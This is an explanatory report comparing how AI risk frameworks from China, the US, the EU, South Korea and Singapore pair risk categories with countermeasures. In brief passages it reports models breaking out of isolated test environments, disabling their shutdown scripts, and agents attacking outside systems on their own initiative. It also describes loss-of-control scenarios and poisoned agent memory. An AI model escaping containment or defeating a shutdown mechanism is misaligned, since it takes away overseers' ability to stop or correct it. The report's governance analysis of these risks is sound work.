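# How national AI safety frameworks match risk categories to countermeasures

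## Risk categories, countermeasures and the links between them

An AI risk framework is a document that identifies ways AI can cause harm and sets out measures to prevent or limit it. Legislatures, government agencies, standards bodies, scientific panels and AI companies all write them. The documents differ widely in length and legal weight, but most list both risk categories and countermeasures. Risk categories are named classes of possible harm or failure, such as data leakage or loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system). Countermeasures are the technical, organisational or legal steps proposed against those risks. Some writers specify which countermeasure addresses which risk, while others leave the matching to the reader.

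Chinese drafters call measures against AI risks "countermeasures", American drafters call them "actions", and researchers usually call them "mitigations". *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 such measures from 13 documents. Following the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional association, it defines a risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence, in this case one that may emerge from developing, deploying or using AI, and a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. This definition of mitigation is broad, and the examples in *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public version of the collection, include watermarks in synthetic media, emergency shutdown procedures, whistleblower channels and background checks on key staff.

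### Who writes frameworks, and what force they have

A law binds everyone within its scope, and an authority can enforce it. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 1 August 2024. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes how the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and logs and to go through a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the legal requirements. South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026.

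A technical standard is a detailed specification that a recognised body has agreed on. It is binding only if a government makes it mandatory or a contract refers to it. China's main framework comes from a standards committee, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), working under the guidance of the country's cyberspace regulator, but it is not itself a standard. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, places the framework at the top of a chain in which national standards build on it, industry rules build on the standards, and companies apply the industry rules when they grade their own systems. The rules become more binding further down the chain. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks more independently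 than a chatbot.

Organisations face no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance. The main American text, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, for organisations of any size and in any sector. Such guidance can become mandatory. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, points out that federal contractors must implement an older NIST catalogue of security controls because procurement rules refer to it, and suggests that the agency's 2026 draft on AI data centres may become binding in the same way. Guidance can also change on political instruction, so a risk can be dropped from a national list for reasons unrelated to whether it has become smaller. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to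 remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework.

Scientific reports have the least formal force. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on risks and on ways of managing them. Legislators may draw on its findings but are not obliged to.

### Four bases for sorting risks

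TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three top-level classes by where they arise. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks come from the use and misuse of the technology. Secondary risks, which the English text also calls "derivative", are the technology's wider effects on society.

Frameworks can also group risks by the harm that results and who suffers it. NIST's 2023 framework describes risks as possible negative effects on individuals, groups, organisations, communities, society and the environment. Grouped this way, a biased hiring tool and a leaky medical database both fall under harm to individuals, even though their technical causes have little in common.

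South Korea's AI Basic Act classifies systems by the area in which they operate. According to OhmyNews, it focuses on ten "high-impact" areas, including energy, health care, nuclear power, hiring, lending, transport and education. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. It has four risk tiers (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), each with its own duties, and a system's tier depends largely on its use.

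The last basis is what a model can do, regardless of how it is used. AI companies apply it to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the third edition of Google DeepMind's rules for its own models. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the company built those rules around Critical Capability Levels. These are thresholds of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

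Every way of sorting risks leaves some cases hard to place. Sorting by use is familiar to companies, but the right class is often unclear. Al-Maamari cites a study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe in which researchers classed 18% of more than 100 AI systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. An opinion piece in OhmyNews objects that a law organised by area cannot keep an agent covered as it moves between areas, though a legislator could reply that the agent is doing something identifiable in each area it enters. Sorting by origin has trouble with agents as well. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment and attacks an outside computer. Under TC260's classification, this is both unexpected model behaviour, which is an inherent risk, and an autonomous cyberattack, which is an application risk. If nobody can stop the agent, it is also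 an escape from human control, which TC260 lists as a secondary risk.

In practice, drafters combine different bases for classifying risks. TC260 sorts risks by origin, then has users grade each one by setting, level of intelligence and scale of application, so that countermeasures can follow the grade.

### Four kinds of link

A pairing is a link, stated in a framework's text, between a risk category and a countermeasure. A direct pairing links a countermeasure to one specific risk. A group pairing links several countermeasures to a class of risks, without stating which measure addresses which risk. A general measure, such as documentation or incident reporting, applies to all risks. An unpaired risk is listed in the framework but has neither a direct nor a group pairing.

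An invented example shows all four. A city health office issues a one-page framework for chatbots in its clinics. The page names three risks: leakage of patient data, false medical answers, and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Three measures follow:

- To prevent leakage of patient data, delete names from stored conversations.
- To reduce technical risks (leakage and false answers), have an outside firm test the chatbot before release.
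- Report every incident to the health office within three days.

Leakage has a direct pairing, since the office wrote the rule about names for that risk alone. Leakage and false answers also share a group pairing with the outside test, which is the only measure paired with false answers. A clinic manager who worries about false answers knows that the test should help, but cannot tell from the page whether the testers will spend their time on wrong dosages or on weak passwords. Emotional dependence is an unpaired risk. The duty to report incidents, a general measure, formally covers it, but it is hard to see what a clinic would report, since dependence builds up slowly and may never produce an incident.

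A reader can apply the same procedure to any framework by searching the countermeasures for the name of a listed risk, then for the name of its class. If neither appears, the risk is unpaired, no matter how many general measures the framework contains.

Two kinds of case require judgement. First, groups of risks vary in size, and a measure for a class of thirty risks is hardly more informative than a general one. Second, some links appear in the wording of the measure itself. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a British government document that lists "Model Evaluation of Dangerous Capabilities" as a measure. The phrase names a class of risk, so it counts as a group pairing, though a loose one.

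### Why the link matters

Unless a framework states which measure addresses which risk, readers cannot check whether it covers the risks it lists. Three risks and three measures on one page look complete, and a reader notices that no measure addresses emotional dependence only by trying to match them. The people who carry out the measures need the links too. An engineer told to "test the system" needs to know what the test should detect, and an auditor needs to know what counts as a pass. Saeri and colleagues say of their own collection that measures without a stated risk are harder to select, implement and evaluate.

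They also graded their 13 documents on how explicitly each maps measures to risks. They found an explicit mapping in seven, an implicit one in two, and none in four. Official texts appear in all three groups. NIST's profile for generative AI and the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have explicit mappings. The British document *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* has an implicit one. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 and a Californian bill of 2024 have none.

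The seven explicit documents hold 539 of the 831 measures in the same study, about two thirds, but the share of measures with a stated purpose is smaller. The researchers graded whole documents, and they report that many individual measures come without any indication of the risk behind them. The most common measures could also apply to almost any risk. Testing and auditing (127 entries) and risk management (125) make up 30% of the collection, while model alignment, the technical work of making a system follow human intentions, has 9 entries. The researchers caution that how often a measure appears does not show how important it is or how many organisations have adopted it. Their sample is English-language and mostly American, British and European, so the proportions do not carry over to China or South Korea.

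Even when a framework explicitly pairs a risk with a countermeasure, the pairing can be vague. "Red teaming" generally means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but Saeri and colleagues found that writers use the term for different methods, aimed at different threats, with little agreement on who should do the work. Two frameworks can therefore use the same term for the countermeasure to a given risk but refer to different activities.

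### Paired, required, effective

A framework that pairs a risk with a countermeasure proposes a response, but the pairing does not show that anyone has to carry it out or that it works. In the clinic example, the rule about deleting names is a direct pairing as soon as the health office publishes it. It becomes a requirement when a law or contract obliges the clinics to follow it. It is effective if less patient data leaks, which might not happen even if every clinic complies, for instance because patients can be recognised from their symptoms and addresses.

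Making a framework legally binding does not guarantee that it is used, either. Al-Maamari notes that national regulators in the EU differ in capacity, which puts consistent enforcement of the AI Act in doubt. OhmyNews reports that by September 2026 the South Korean authorities had received only about ten requests to confirm whether a system was high-impact. This may be because companies find the categories clear, or because few have checked whether the categories apply to them.

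Evidence on how well countermeasures work has to come from sources other than the frameworks. Saeri and colleagues did not assess effectiveness. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) comes closer because it starts from real AI incidents and classifies what organisations did in response, adding categories to the MIT taxonomy where needed. This separates measures that organisations have used from measures that exist only in documents. A response after an incident is still weak evidence of prevention, since nobody observes what would have happened without it. Failures can be more informative. TC260 cites industry reports of models that exploited configuration flaws to break out of isolated test environments and enter real outside systems, even though the developers had applied isolation, a standard countermeasure.

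### The frameworks in late 2026

Several of the main texts are new or under revision. TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), after editions in 2024 and 2025. The second edition kept the overall structure of the first, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, describes the contents of 3.0 as recommendations.

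The American framework is still version 1.0. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, a revision is under way and the generative AI profile dates from 26 July 2024. The framework also remains on *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST last edited on 30 September 2026. The page's title is the agency's current name for its AI work. Under the same name, NIST (2026) issued a draft in November that sets out attacks on AI agents and corresponding mitigations. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

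Singapore's government launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 as guidance for organisations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current text, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is version 1.5. Singapore also has a general framework from 2020 and one for generative AI, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood dates to 2024. More changes are likely because the government is reviewing its frameworks, according to a minister quoted on 7 October in CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). South Korea's science ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, with a target of January 2027.

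The EU's 2025 code of practice supplements the AI Act for the most capable models and binds the companies that sign it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reads commitments 2 to 4 as covering the assessment of systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to those models) and commitments 5 and 6 as covering their mitigation. Britain has no general AI statute and leaves most rules to sector regulators.

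| Framework | Issuer | Version and date | Binding? | Basis of sorting | Kind of pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, China | 3.0, 14 September 2026 | No | Where the risk arises | At least group: a set of measures for each class |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, United States | 1.0, 26 January 2023; under revision | No | Resulting harm | General; users match measures to their own risks |
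| Generative AI Profile | NIST, United States | 26 July 2024 | No | Mainly resulting harm | Direct and group: actions tagged with risks |
| AI Act | European Union | In force since 1 August 2024; duties phased in | Yes | Mainly area of use, in four tiers | Group: duties for each tier |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Union | 2025 | On signatories | What the model can do | Explicit in the third draft |
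| AI Basic Act | South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Area of use | Group: duties for high-impact uses |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA, Singapore | 1.5, 20 May 2026; updated 5 June | No | Type of system (agents) | Mostly general |
| Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, United Kingdom | 2023 | No | What the model can do | Implicit, in the wording of measures |
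| International AI Safety Report | International expert panel | 2025 edition, as graded by Saeri and colleagues | No | Where the risk arises | None |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Company's own rules | What the model can do | Safeguards triggered by thresholds |

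## China: countermeasures listed under each class of risk

China's AI Safety Governance Framework has appeared in three editions, on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, each during the country's annual Cybersecurity Week. Each edition classifies the risks, lists technical countermeasures under headings that repeat the risk classes, and then adds governance measures for regulators, companies and industry bodies. Xinhua gives the official formula for this sequence as "risk classification, technical response, comprehensive governance". The shared headings match every risk to countermeasures at least at the level of its class. This matching is more useful for some classes than others, because some measures have little to do with the risks in their class.

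### Authors and legal status

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates data and AI as well as the internet, guides TC260's work on the framework. The lead drafters have changed between editions. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, led the drafting of edition 2.0, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Sheehan and Singer (2025) report that edition 2.0's acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei as well as laboratories, universities and technical bodies close to the government. Xinhua names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology as the lead drafters of edition 3.0.

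No edition is binding. The announcement of 2.0 calls it a technical document of the committee. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces an interview about 3.0 with Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. He describes the framework as guidance, but says regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He adds that companies that follow it voluntarily gain credibility with their customers.

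Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main readers of edition 2.0 are Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, although the official English translation that comes with every edition suggests a foreign audience. The launch took place at a domestic event, and a week later China presented a different initiative at the United Nations. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with NIST's voluntary guidance in the United States, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

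### Edition 1.0 in numbers

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides 26 risks into two classes, 13 inherent and 13 application. It lists 21 technical measures against these risks, under the same seven headings. The last column of the table below counts the links in the correspondence table at the back of the document.

| Heading | Class | Risks | Technical measures | Links in TC260's own table |
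|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | Inherent | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Data | Inherent | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| AI systems | Inherent | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cyberspace | Application | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Real world | Application | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cognitive | Application | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ethical | Application | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 26 | 21 | 39 |

The six risks from models and algorithms are poor explainability, bias, weak robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output, and adversarial attacks, which use inputs crafted to mislead the model. For all six, developers should keep improving explainability and adopt secure development standards that remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible and make models more robust. Secure development is the only measure under this heading that applies to model theft.

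The data heading lists more measures than risks, and the measures are more specific. Under these measures, developers should filter out wrong and biased data, follow the rules on personal information at every step from collection to deletion, and keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets.

TC260's five cyberspace risks include the abuse of AI for cyberattacks, such as cracking passwords, writing malicious code or sending phishing emails. The two countermeasures under the cyberspace heading are to protect the model from interference and tampering while it runs, and to ensure that it complies with the law when it outputs sensitive personal information or important data. Neither would stop a criminal from using an intact model to write malicious code, so although this risk is listed under a heading with countermeasures, none of them addresses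 it.

TC260 lists CBRN misuse under real-world risks because AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design or obtain CBRN weapons. The measure listed there is to trace the end use of AI systems. Another relevant measure, excluding weapons data from training sets, is listed under data risks. A developer would want both, because exclusion works before the model exists and tracing works after its release, but a reader who checks only the real-world heading will find only tracing.

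The document also contains ten governance measures and 35 safety guidelines. Ten of the guidelines are for developers, ten for service providers, nine for users in key sectors and six for the general public. Under the guidelines, developers should secure their model training environments, including by encrypting data, and users in key sectors should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Encryption would help against theft, but the guidelines don't link it to that risk.

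### Testing the correspondence table

The correspondence table fills the last pages of edition 1.0 but is not in its list of contents. It matches each of the 26 risks to at least one of the 21 technical measures, cited by number, and every measure appears at least once.

TC260's table also links risks to specific measures within each heading. It has 39 links, compared with the 76 it would have if every measure applied to every risk under the same heading. Seventeen of the risks have only one measure, but several risks often share that measure. The secure development standards cover five of the six model and algorithm risks, and protection from tampering covers four of the five cyberspace risks.

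Some rows do not survive a comparison with the text of the measures.

| Risk | Measure in TC260's table | Closer match elsewhere in edition 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse for cyberattacks | Protect the running model from interference and tampering | Cut features that people might abuse (real world) |
| Users who cannot tell AI output from other content | Protect the running model from interference and tampering | Label outputs clearly (AI systems) |
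| Economic and social security risks, such as errors in self-driving or diagnosis | Trace end use to prevent weapons manufacture | Emergency controls in key sectors (ethical) |
| Misuse of dual-use technology, including weapons | Limit services to the user's situation; trace end use | Exclude weapons data from training (data) |
| Exploitation of defects and backdoors | Disclose how systems work and label outputs; protect platforms that host several models | Track and repair vulnerabilities (AI systems) |

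The row on economic and social risks is the oddest, because it lists tracing weapons manufacture as a countermeasure to unrelated problems such as a hallucinated diagnosis or a power grid outage. The drafters may have confused the letters of two measures, since the neighbouring one, which keeps a system within a preset scope of service, would make some sense.

The other mismatches arise because each row cites only measures from the risk's own heading, although several of the best matches are under a different one. The clearest case is training-data exclusion, which the table lists for improper training content and data leakage but not for weapons misuse. For the same reason, the table gives cyber weapons two different sets of countermeasures. TC260 mentions AI that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities under two risks, abuse for cyberattacks and misuse of dual-use technology. The table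 assigns protection from tampering to the first, and service limits and end-use tracing to the second.

Another column lists governance measures, which fill some of the gaps. For application risks, these include the system for tracing AI services, which has rules for labelling AI output. Labelling therefore applies to the risk that users cannot recognise AI content, but only as one of five measures shared by all 13 application risks.

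Edition 1.0 places loss of control among the ethical risks and lists one technical measure for it. The risk covers AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. The measure is efficient emergency management for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and fields that affect public health and safety, so it would not apply to a model still in its developer's laboratory.

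### Edition 2.0: new risks

Edition 2.0 added the third class, secondary risks. SESEC, which advises European standards bodies on China, says these include job replacement, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the whole document and regard the pairing of specific risks with technical countermeasures as its core. They focus mostly on open-source models, labour, weapons knowledge and loss of control.

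An open-source model here means one that lets anyone download and change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Edition 1.0 listed flaws that pass from a foundation model to the products built on it, but did not mention open source. According to Sheehan and Singer, Edition 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that flaws could spread through the many products that use these models, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". Its countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models.

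Sheehan and Singer call this response unsatisfying, though they consider it significant that the drafters acknowledged the risk at all. Their criticism applies more strongly to criminal misuse. An assessment can help a company that wants to build on a sound model, but it has no effect on a criminal who downloads a model to remove its safeguards, because that person will not ask for an assessment or act on one.

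The drafters warned of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. They named one route specifically, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and uses what it finds in its answer. Sheehan and Singer report that one countermeasure is to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, in almost the same wording as edition 1.0. This does not address retrieval, because a model that learned nothing about nerve agents in training can still summarise a document about them that it retrieves later. The retrieval route needs a filter on the documents or on the answers.

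Edition 2.0 made the countermeasures for loss of control more concrete. It proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and its new appendix on trustworthy AI called for a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. Engineers can build a circuit breaker and test whether it stops the system, which they could not do with the general emergency management in edition 1.0. However, a stop mechanism depends on the system not interfering with it, and edition 3.0 describes models that reportedly disabled the script meant to shut them down.

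Edition 2.0 says that AI diminishes the value of labour as a factor of production and sharply reduces demand for traditional work. Edition 1.0 had only a vague remark about changing views of employment. Sheehan and Singer report a countermeasure for each of the other three subjects but none for labour. This is weak evidence of a gap, since they did not set out to list every measure. But it is also hard to imagine a technical countermeasure to falling demand for workers, and retraining and unemployment insurance are matters for other ministries.

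### Five levels of risk

Edition 2.0 also introduced a five-level scale for grading risks. SESEC gives the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Edition 1.0 had recommended grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and registering those above a certain computing capacity, but it had no scale.

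The grade distinguishes between systems that share the same class of risk. A tool that summarises meetings in one office and an agent that switches loads on a provincial power grid might run on the same model and share the inherent risk of hallucination, so both operators get the same list of measures under the classification. But the two systems differ in all three grading factors. The grid operator should end up with a much higher level, which is a reason to apply the measures more strictly.

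The grading scheme does not assign countermeasures to each risk level. The drafters asked sector regulators to adapt the scale and write it into their own rules. Without those rules, two companies could agree that a risk is "considerable" and still respond quite differently. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme high-level and somewhat bureaucratic.

The five levels date from 2025, although OhmyNews treats them as new in edition 3.0. Edition 3.0 keeps the three factors, makes matching measures to risk levels part of its principles, and devotes its first appendix to the grading rules.

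### Edition 3.0: agents, robots and cyberattacks

The preface to TC260's third edition attributes the revision to AI's shift from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The class of inherent risks now has 17 entries, up from 13 in edition 1.0. Defects in synthetic data (data generated by AI to train other systems) and unreliable safety mechanisms now each have their own entry. The drafters criticise closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and no developer can repair every copy.

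The class of application risks begins with three headings that were not in edition 1.0. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical body, such as a robot or a vehicle.

| Heading | Risks |
|---|---|
| Agents | Abuse of identity and permissions; faulty reasoning and planning; hijacked or poisoned tools; distorted, polluted or stolen memory |
| Embodied AI | Distorted perception; physical damage and injury; harm from close contact with people; failures that spread through groups of machines |
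| Impact on cybersecurity | Attack capabilities in more hands; defences that fall behind; agents that attack on their own initiative |

According to Wen, the headings are separate because earlier regulation dealt with real-world behaviour and information that people brought into cyberspace, whereas an agent's actions in cyberspace can now affect the physical world.

The new cybersecurity heading also changes what a countermeasure has to do. Edition 1.0 covered people who abuse AI to attack others, while edition 3.0 includes an agent that has a legitimate task but exceeds its rules and decides on an attack by itself. Checking customers or removing features they might abuse is of little use if no customer has bad intentions. Edition 3.0 describes this risk in a box prompted by reports from research and testing, which already names three safeguards: constraints on the model's behaviour, sandbox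 isolation (running software in a closed environment for safety) and real-time monitoring. According to the box, faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations when these safeguards are too weak.

Edition 3.0 still classes supply cut-offs as an inherent risk. Under computing facilities and operating environment, it lists "unilateral coercive measures" by certain countries, such as export controls, that interrupt the supply of chips, software, tools and services. OhmyNews considers this the most notable clause of 3.0, but edition 1.0 had almost the same entry, without services. The classification is odd, because an export ban is a foreign government's decision and not a flaw in a model. It also affects which countermeasures are paired with the risk. In edition 1.0, the technical measure was to consider supply chain security and repair vulnerabilities in hardware and software, which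 does not make up for a shortage of chips. The governance measures addressed the shortage more directly, through joint chip development and more diverse suppliers.

Edition 3.0 has one section of countermeasures for each of the three classes of risk. In the English text, application risks take up about ten pages and the measures against them about five, while secondary risks and their measures take up about three pages each. The section headings pair risks with measures only by class, so they don't show which measure, if any, addresses supply cut-offs or polluted agent memory. The table of contents lists no correspondence table, but the one in edition 1.0 didn't either.

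The governance part now has five headings, including one for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision and with some tolerance for error. According to OhmyNews, the text provides for entry criteria by sector and conditions for exemption from liability.

An appendix on managing the risks of agents is the most detailed treatment of a single technology. OhmyNews describes four of its requirements. An agent should have a unique identity and only the permissions that its task needs. A person should approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and clear up any processes still running. The newspaper compares these requirements to managing staff from hiring to departure.

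These four requirements fit the abuse of identity and permissions very well. TC260's description of that risk mentions stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive authorisation, and each clearly corresponds to one of the four. The requirements help less with polluted memory. An agent with a valid identity and narrow permissions can still act on a false refund policy that an attacker has planted in its memory, unless the refund is large enough to need human approval.

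Edition 3.0 also revisits open-source models. In the interview with Wen, the presenter says it now specifies prohibited acts in downloading and using them. Unlike the assessment in edition 2.0, a prohibition at least covers users who modify a model. But the document has no legal force, so nobody can penalize a violation without a law or contract that backs the prohibition.

### From the framework to standards and rules

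Labelling is the best example of a measure that has gone from the framework to a requirement. In September 2024, edition 1.0 listed the risk that users cannot recognise AI content, and proposed standards for explicit and implicit labels. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that some of the labelling standards were final and in effect by October 2025.

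Labelling may have become binding sooner than most measures because it serves an existing priority. Sheehan and Singer point out that control over politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and labour as secondary concerns. The framework does not rank its risks, so the order in which measures become binding is better evidence of official priorities than the text is.

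The grading scale is also being developed into a standard. Ten days after the release of edition 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on classifying and grading AI applications. China already has a document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, whose GB/Z prefix marks it as non-mandatory technical guidance. According to OhmyNews, the appendix to edition 3.0 extends it to the whole life of an agent.

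Departments outside TC260 have also made policy on agents. On 8 May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued opinions on the regulated use and innovative development of agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, names the economic planner and the industry ministry as co-issuers. The opinions identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They also say that users should know about the decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. The opinions come close to pairing a risk directly with countermeasures, and a tester could examine each of the four abilities separately.

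The Standard refers to rules and requirements, but a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, classifies the text as a policy document. The commentary also shows that the issuers divide risks into inherent, supply-chain and application-derived risks. TC260 counts supply-chain risks as inherent, so a company that follows both texts has to classify the same supply-chain problem under a different category for each.

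Existing law can give these measures some force before any new standard does, even where only voluntary texts recommend them. The lawyers set out the liability that may follow from each of nine common agent risks. For example, a customer-service agent that should only look up orders may also have permission to issue refunds. If it pays out money by mistake, its operator may face claims for failing to set reasonable limits on permissions. The lawyers also warn that a company without proper logs may be unable to prove in a dispute who authorised an action.

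China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. Any measures the standard adopts from the May policy or TC260's appendix will become mandatory for developers.

A binding standard also needs tests of whether companies meet it. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in a state television report carried by China National Radio (2026) that China still lacks routine professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Polluted training data was already among the best-covered risks in the table of edition 1.0 two years earlier, with five technical measures.

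In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance wanted industry bodies to collect case studies, share incident reports, and write their own standards, some of which could later become national ones.

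## United States: actions tagged with the risks they address

TC260 links measures to risks by placing both under the same heading, whereas NIST's Generative AI Profile tags each of its 212 suggested actions with the risks it addresses. The tags are in the last column of the Profile's tables. One action can therefore address very different kinds of risk, and readers can count how many actions address each risk.

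### Four functions and a profile

NIST's general framework of 2023 describes good practice under four functions, but does not tag actions with the risks they address. Govern covers policies, roles and lines of responsibility. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what might go wrong. Measure covers tests and other ways of tracking risks. Manage covers responding to risks by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting them.

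Each function has numbered subcategories that describe a desired result. Under Measure 2.6, for example, an organisation regularly evaluates a system for safety and shows that the remaining risk is within its own tolerance. Each organisation supplies its own risks, so a bank can apply Measure 2.6 to unfair credit scores and a hospital to missed diagnoses.

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) covers models that generate text, images, audio or video. NIST wrote it under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the profile is still on NIST's website. Its actions fall under 49 of the framework's subcategories. These tagged actions add to the general actions in the framework and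 its companion Playbook, which also apply to generative AI.

### How the tags work

A typical row, with the action paraphrased, looks like this:

| Action ID | Suggested action | GAI risks |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.6-007 | Test at regular intervals whether anyone could get around the system's safeguards | CBRN Information or Capabilities; Information Security |

"GAI" is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI. The identifier marks the seventh action under Measure 2.6. The two tags make sense together because a person who gets around a model's safeguards might want instructions for a nerve agent or help with a cyberattack. An action with one tag is a direct pairing, and an action with two or more tags is a group pairing, though the group is usually small.

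The profile's tables contain 430 tags in total, about two per action. The last column below shows how many actions are tagged with that risk alone.

| Risk | What it covers | Actions with this tag | Actions with only this tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Integrity | False or misleading content that spreads at scale, by accident or on purpose | 73 | 24 |
| Human-AI Configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, treat it as human, or become attached to it | 58 | 17 |
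| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, overly uniform output | 57 | 13 |
| Information Security | Easier cyberattacks with the help of AI, and attacks on AI systems | 51 | 11 |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Third-party data, models or software that nobody has vetted or can trace | 36 | 10 |
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 31 | 0 |
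| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime | 31 | 2 |
| Data Privacy | Leaks, misuse or unwelcome inference of personal data | 29 | 2 |
| Intellectual Property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | 28 | 1 |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence | 18 | 4 |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent | 14 | 0 |
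| Environmental Impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models | 4 | 3 |
| Total | | 430 | 87 |

One action on acceptable use policies also has the tag "Civil Rights violations". The total excludes this tag because it is not one of the twelve risks.

In their study of mitigations, Saeri and colleagues extracted 203 measures from the profile, nine fewer than its 212 actions. They took only items that met their definition of a mitigation, which probably explains the difference. GV-1.6-002, under which an organisation decides which AI systems it can leave out of its inventory, is a likely exclusion because such an exemption hardly reduces risk.

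### The most and least served risks

About a third of all actions address Information Integrity, and fewer than one in fifty address Environmental Impacts. This gap reflects how NIST wrote the profile more than the size of the risks. NIST acknowledges that the actions mainly address the four topics on which a public working group advised it: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed). Most of the provenance actions are tagged Information Integrity, and none of the four topics has much to do with energy.

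Listing many actions for a risk doesn't guarantee good protection against it. GovAI, a research organisation, said in its *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* that some actions in the April 2024 draft relied on technology that was not yet mature, including several ways of identifying AI-generated content. GovAI recommended sorting the actions by the maturity of the technology they need. NIST kept the tables in the order of the framework's subcategories, so a reader cannot tell from them which of the 73 Information Integrity actions a company could carry out immediately.

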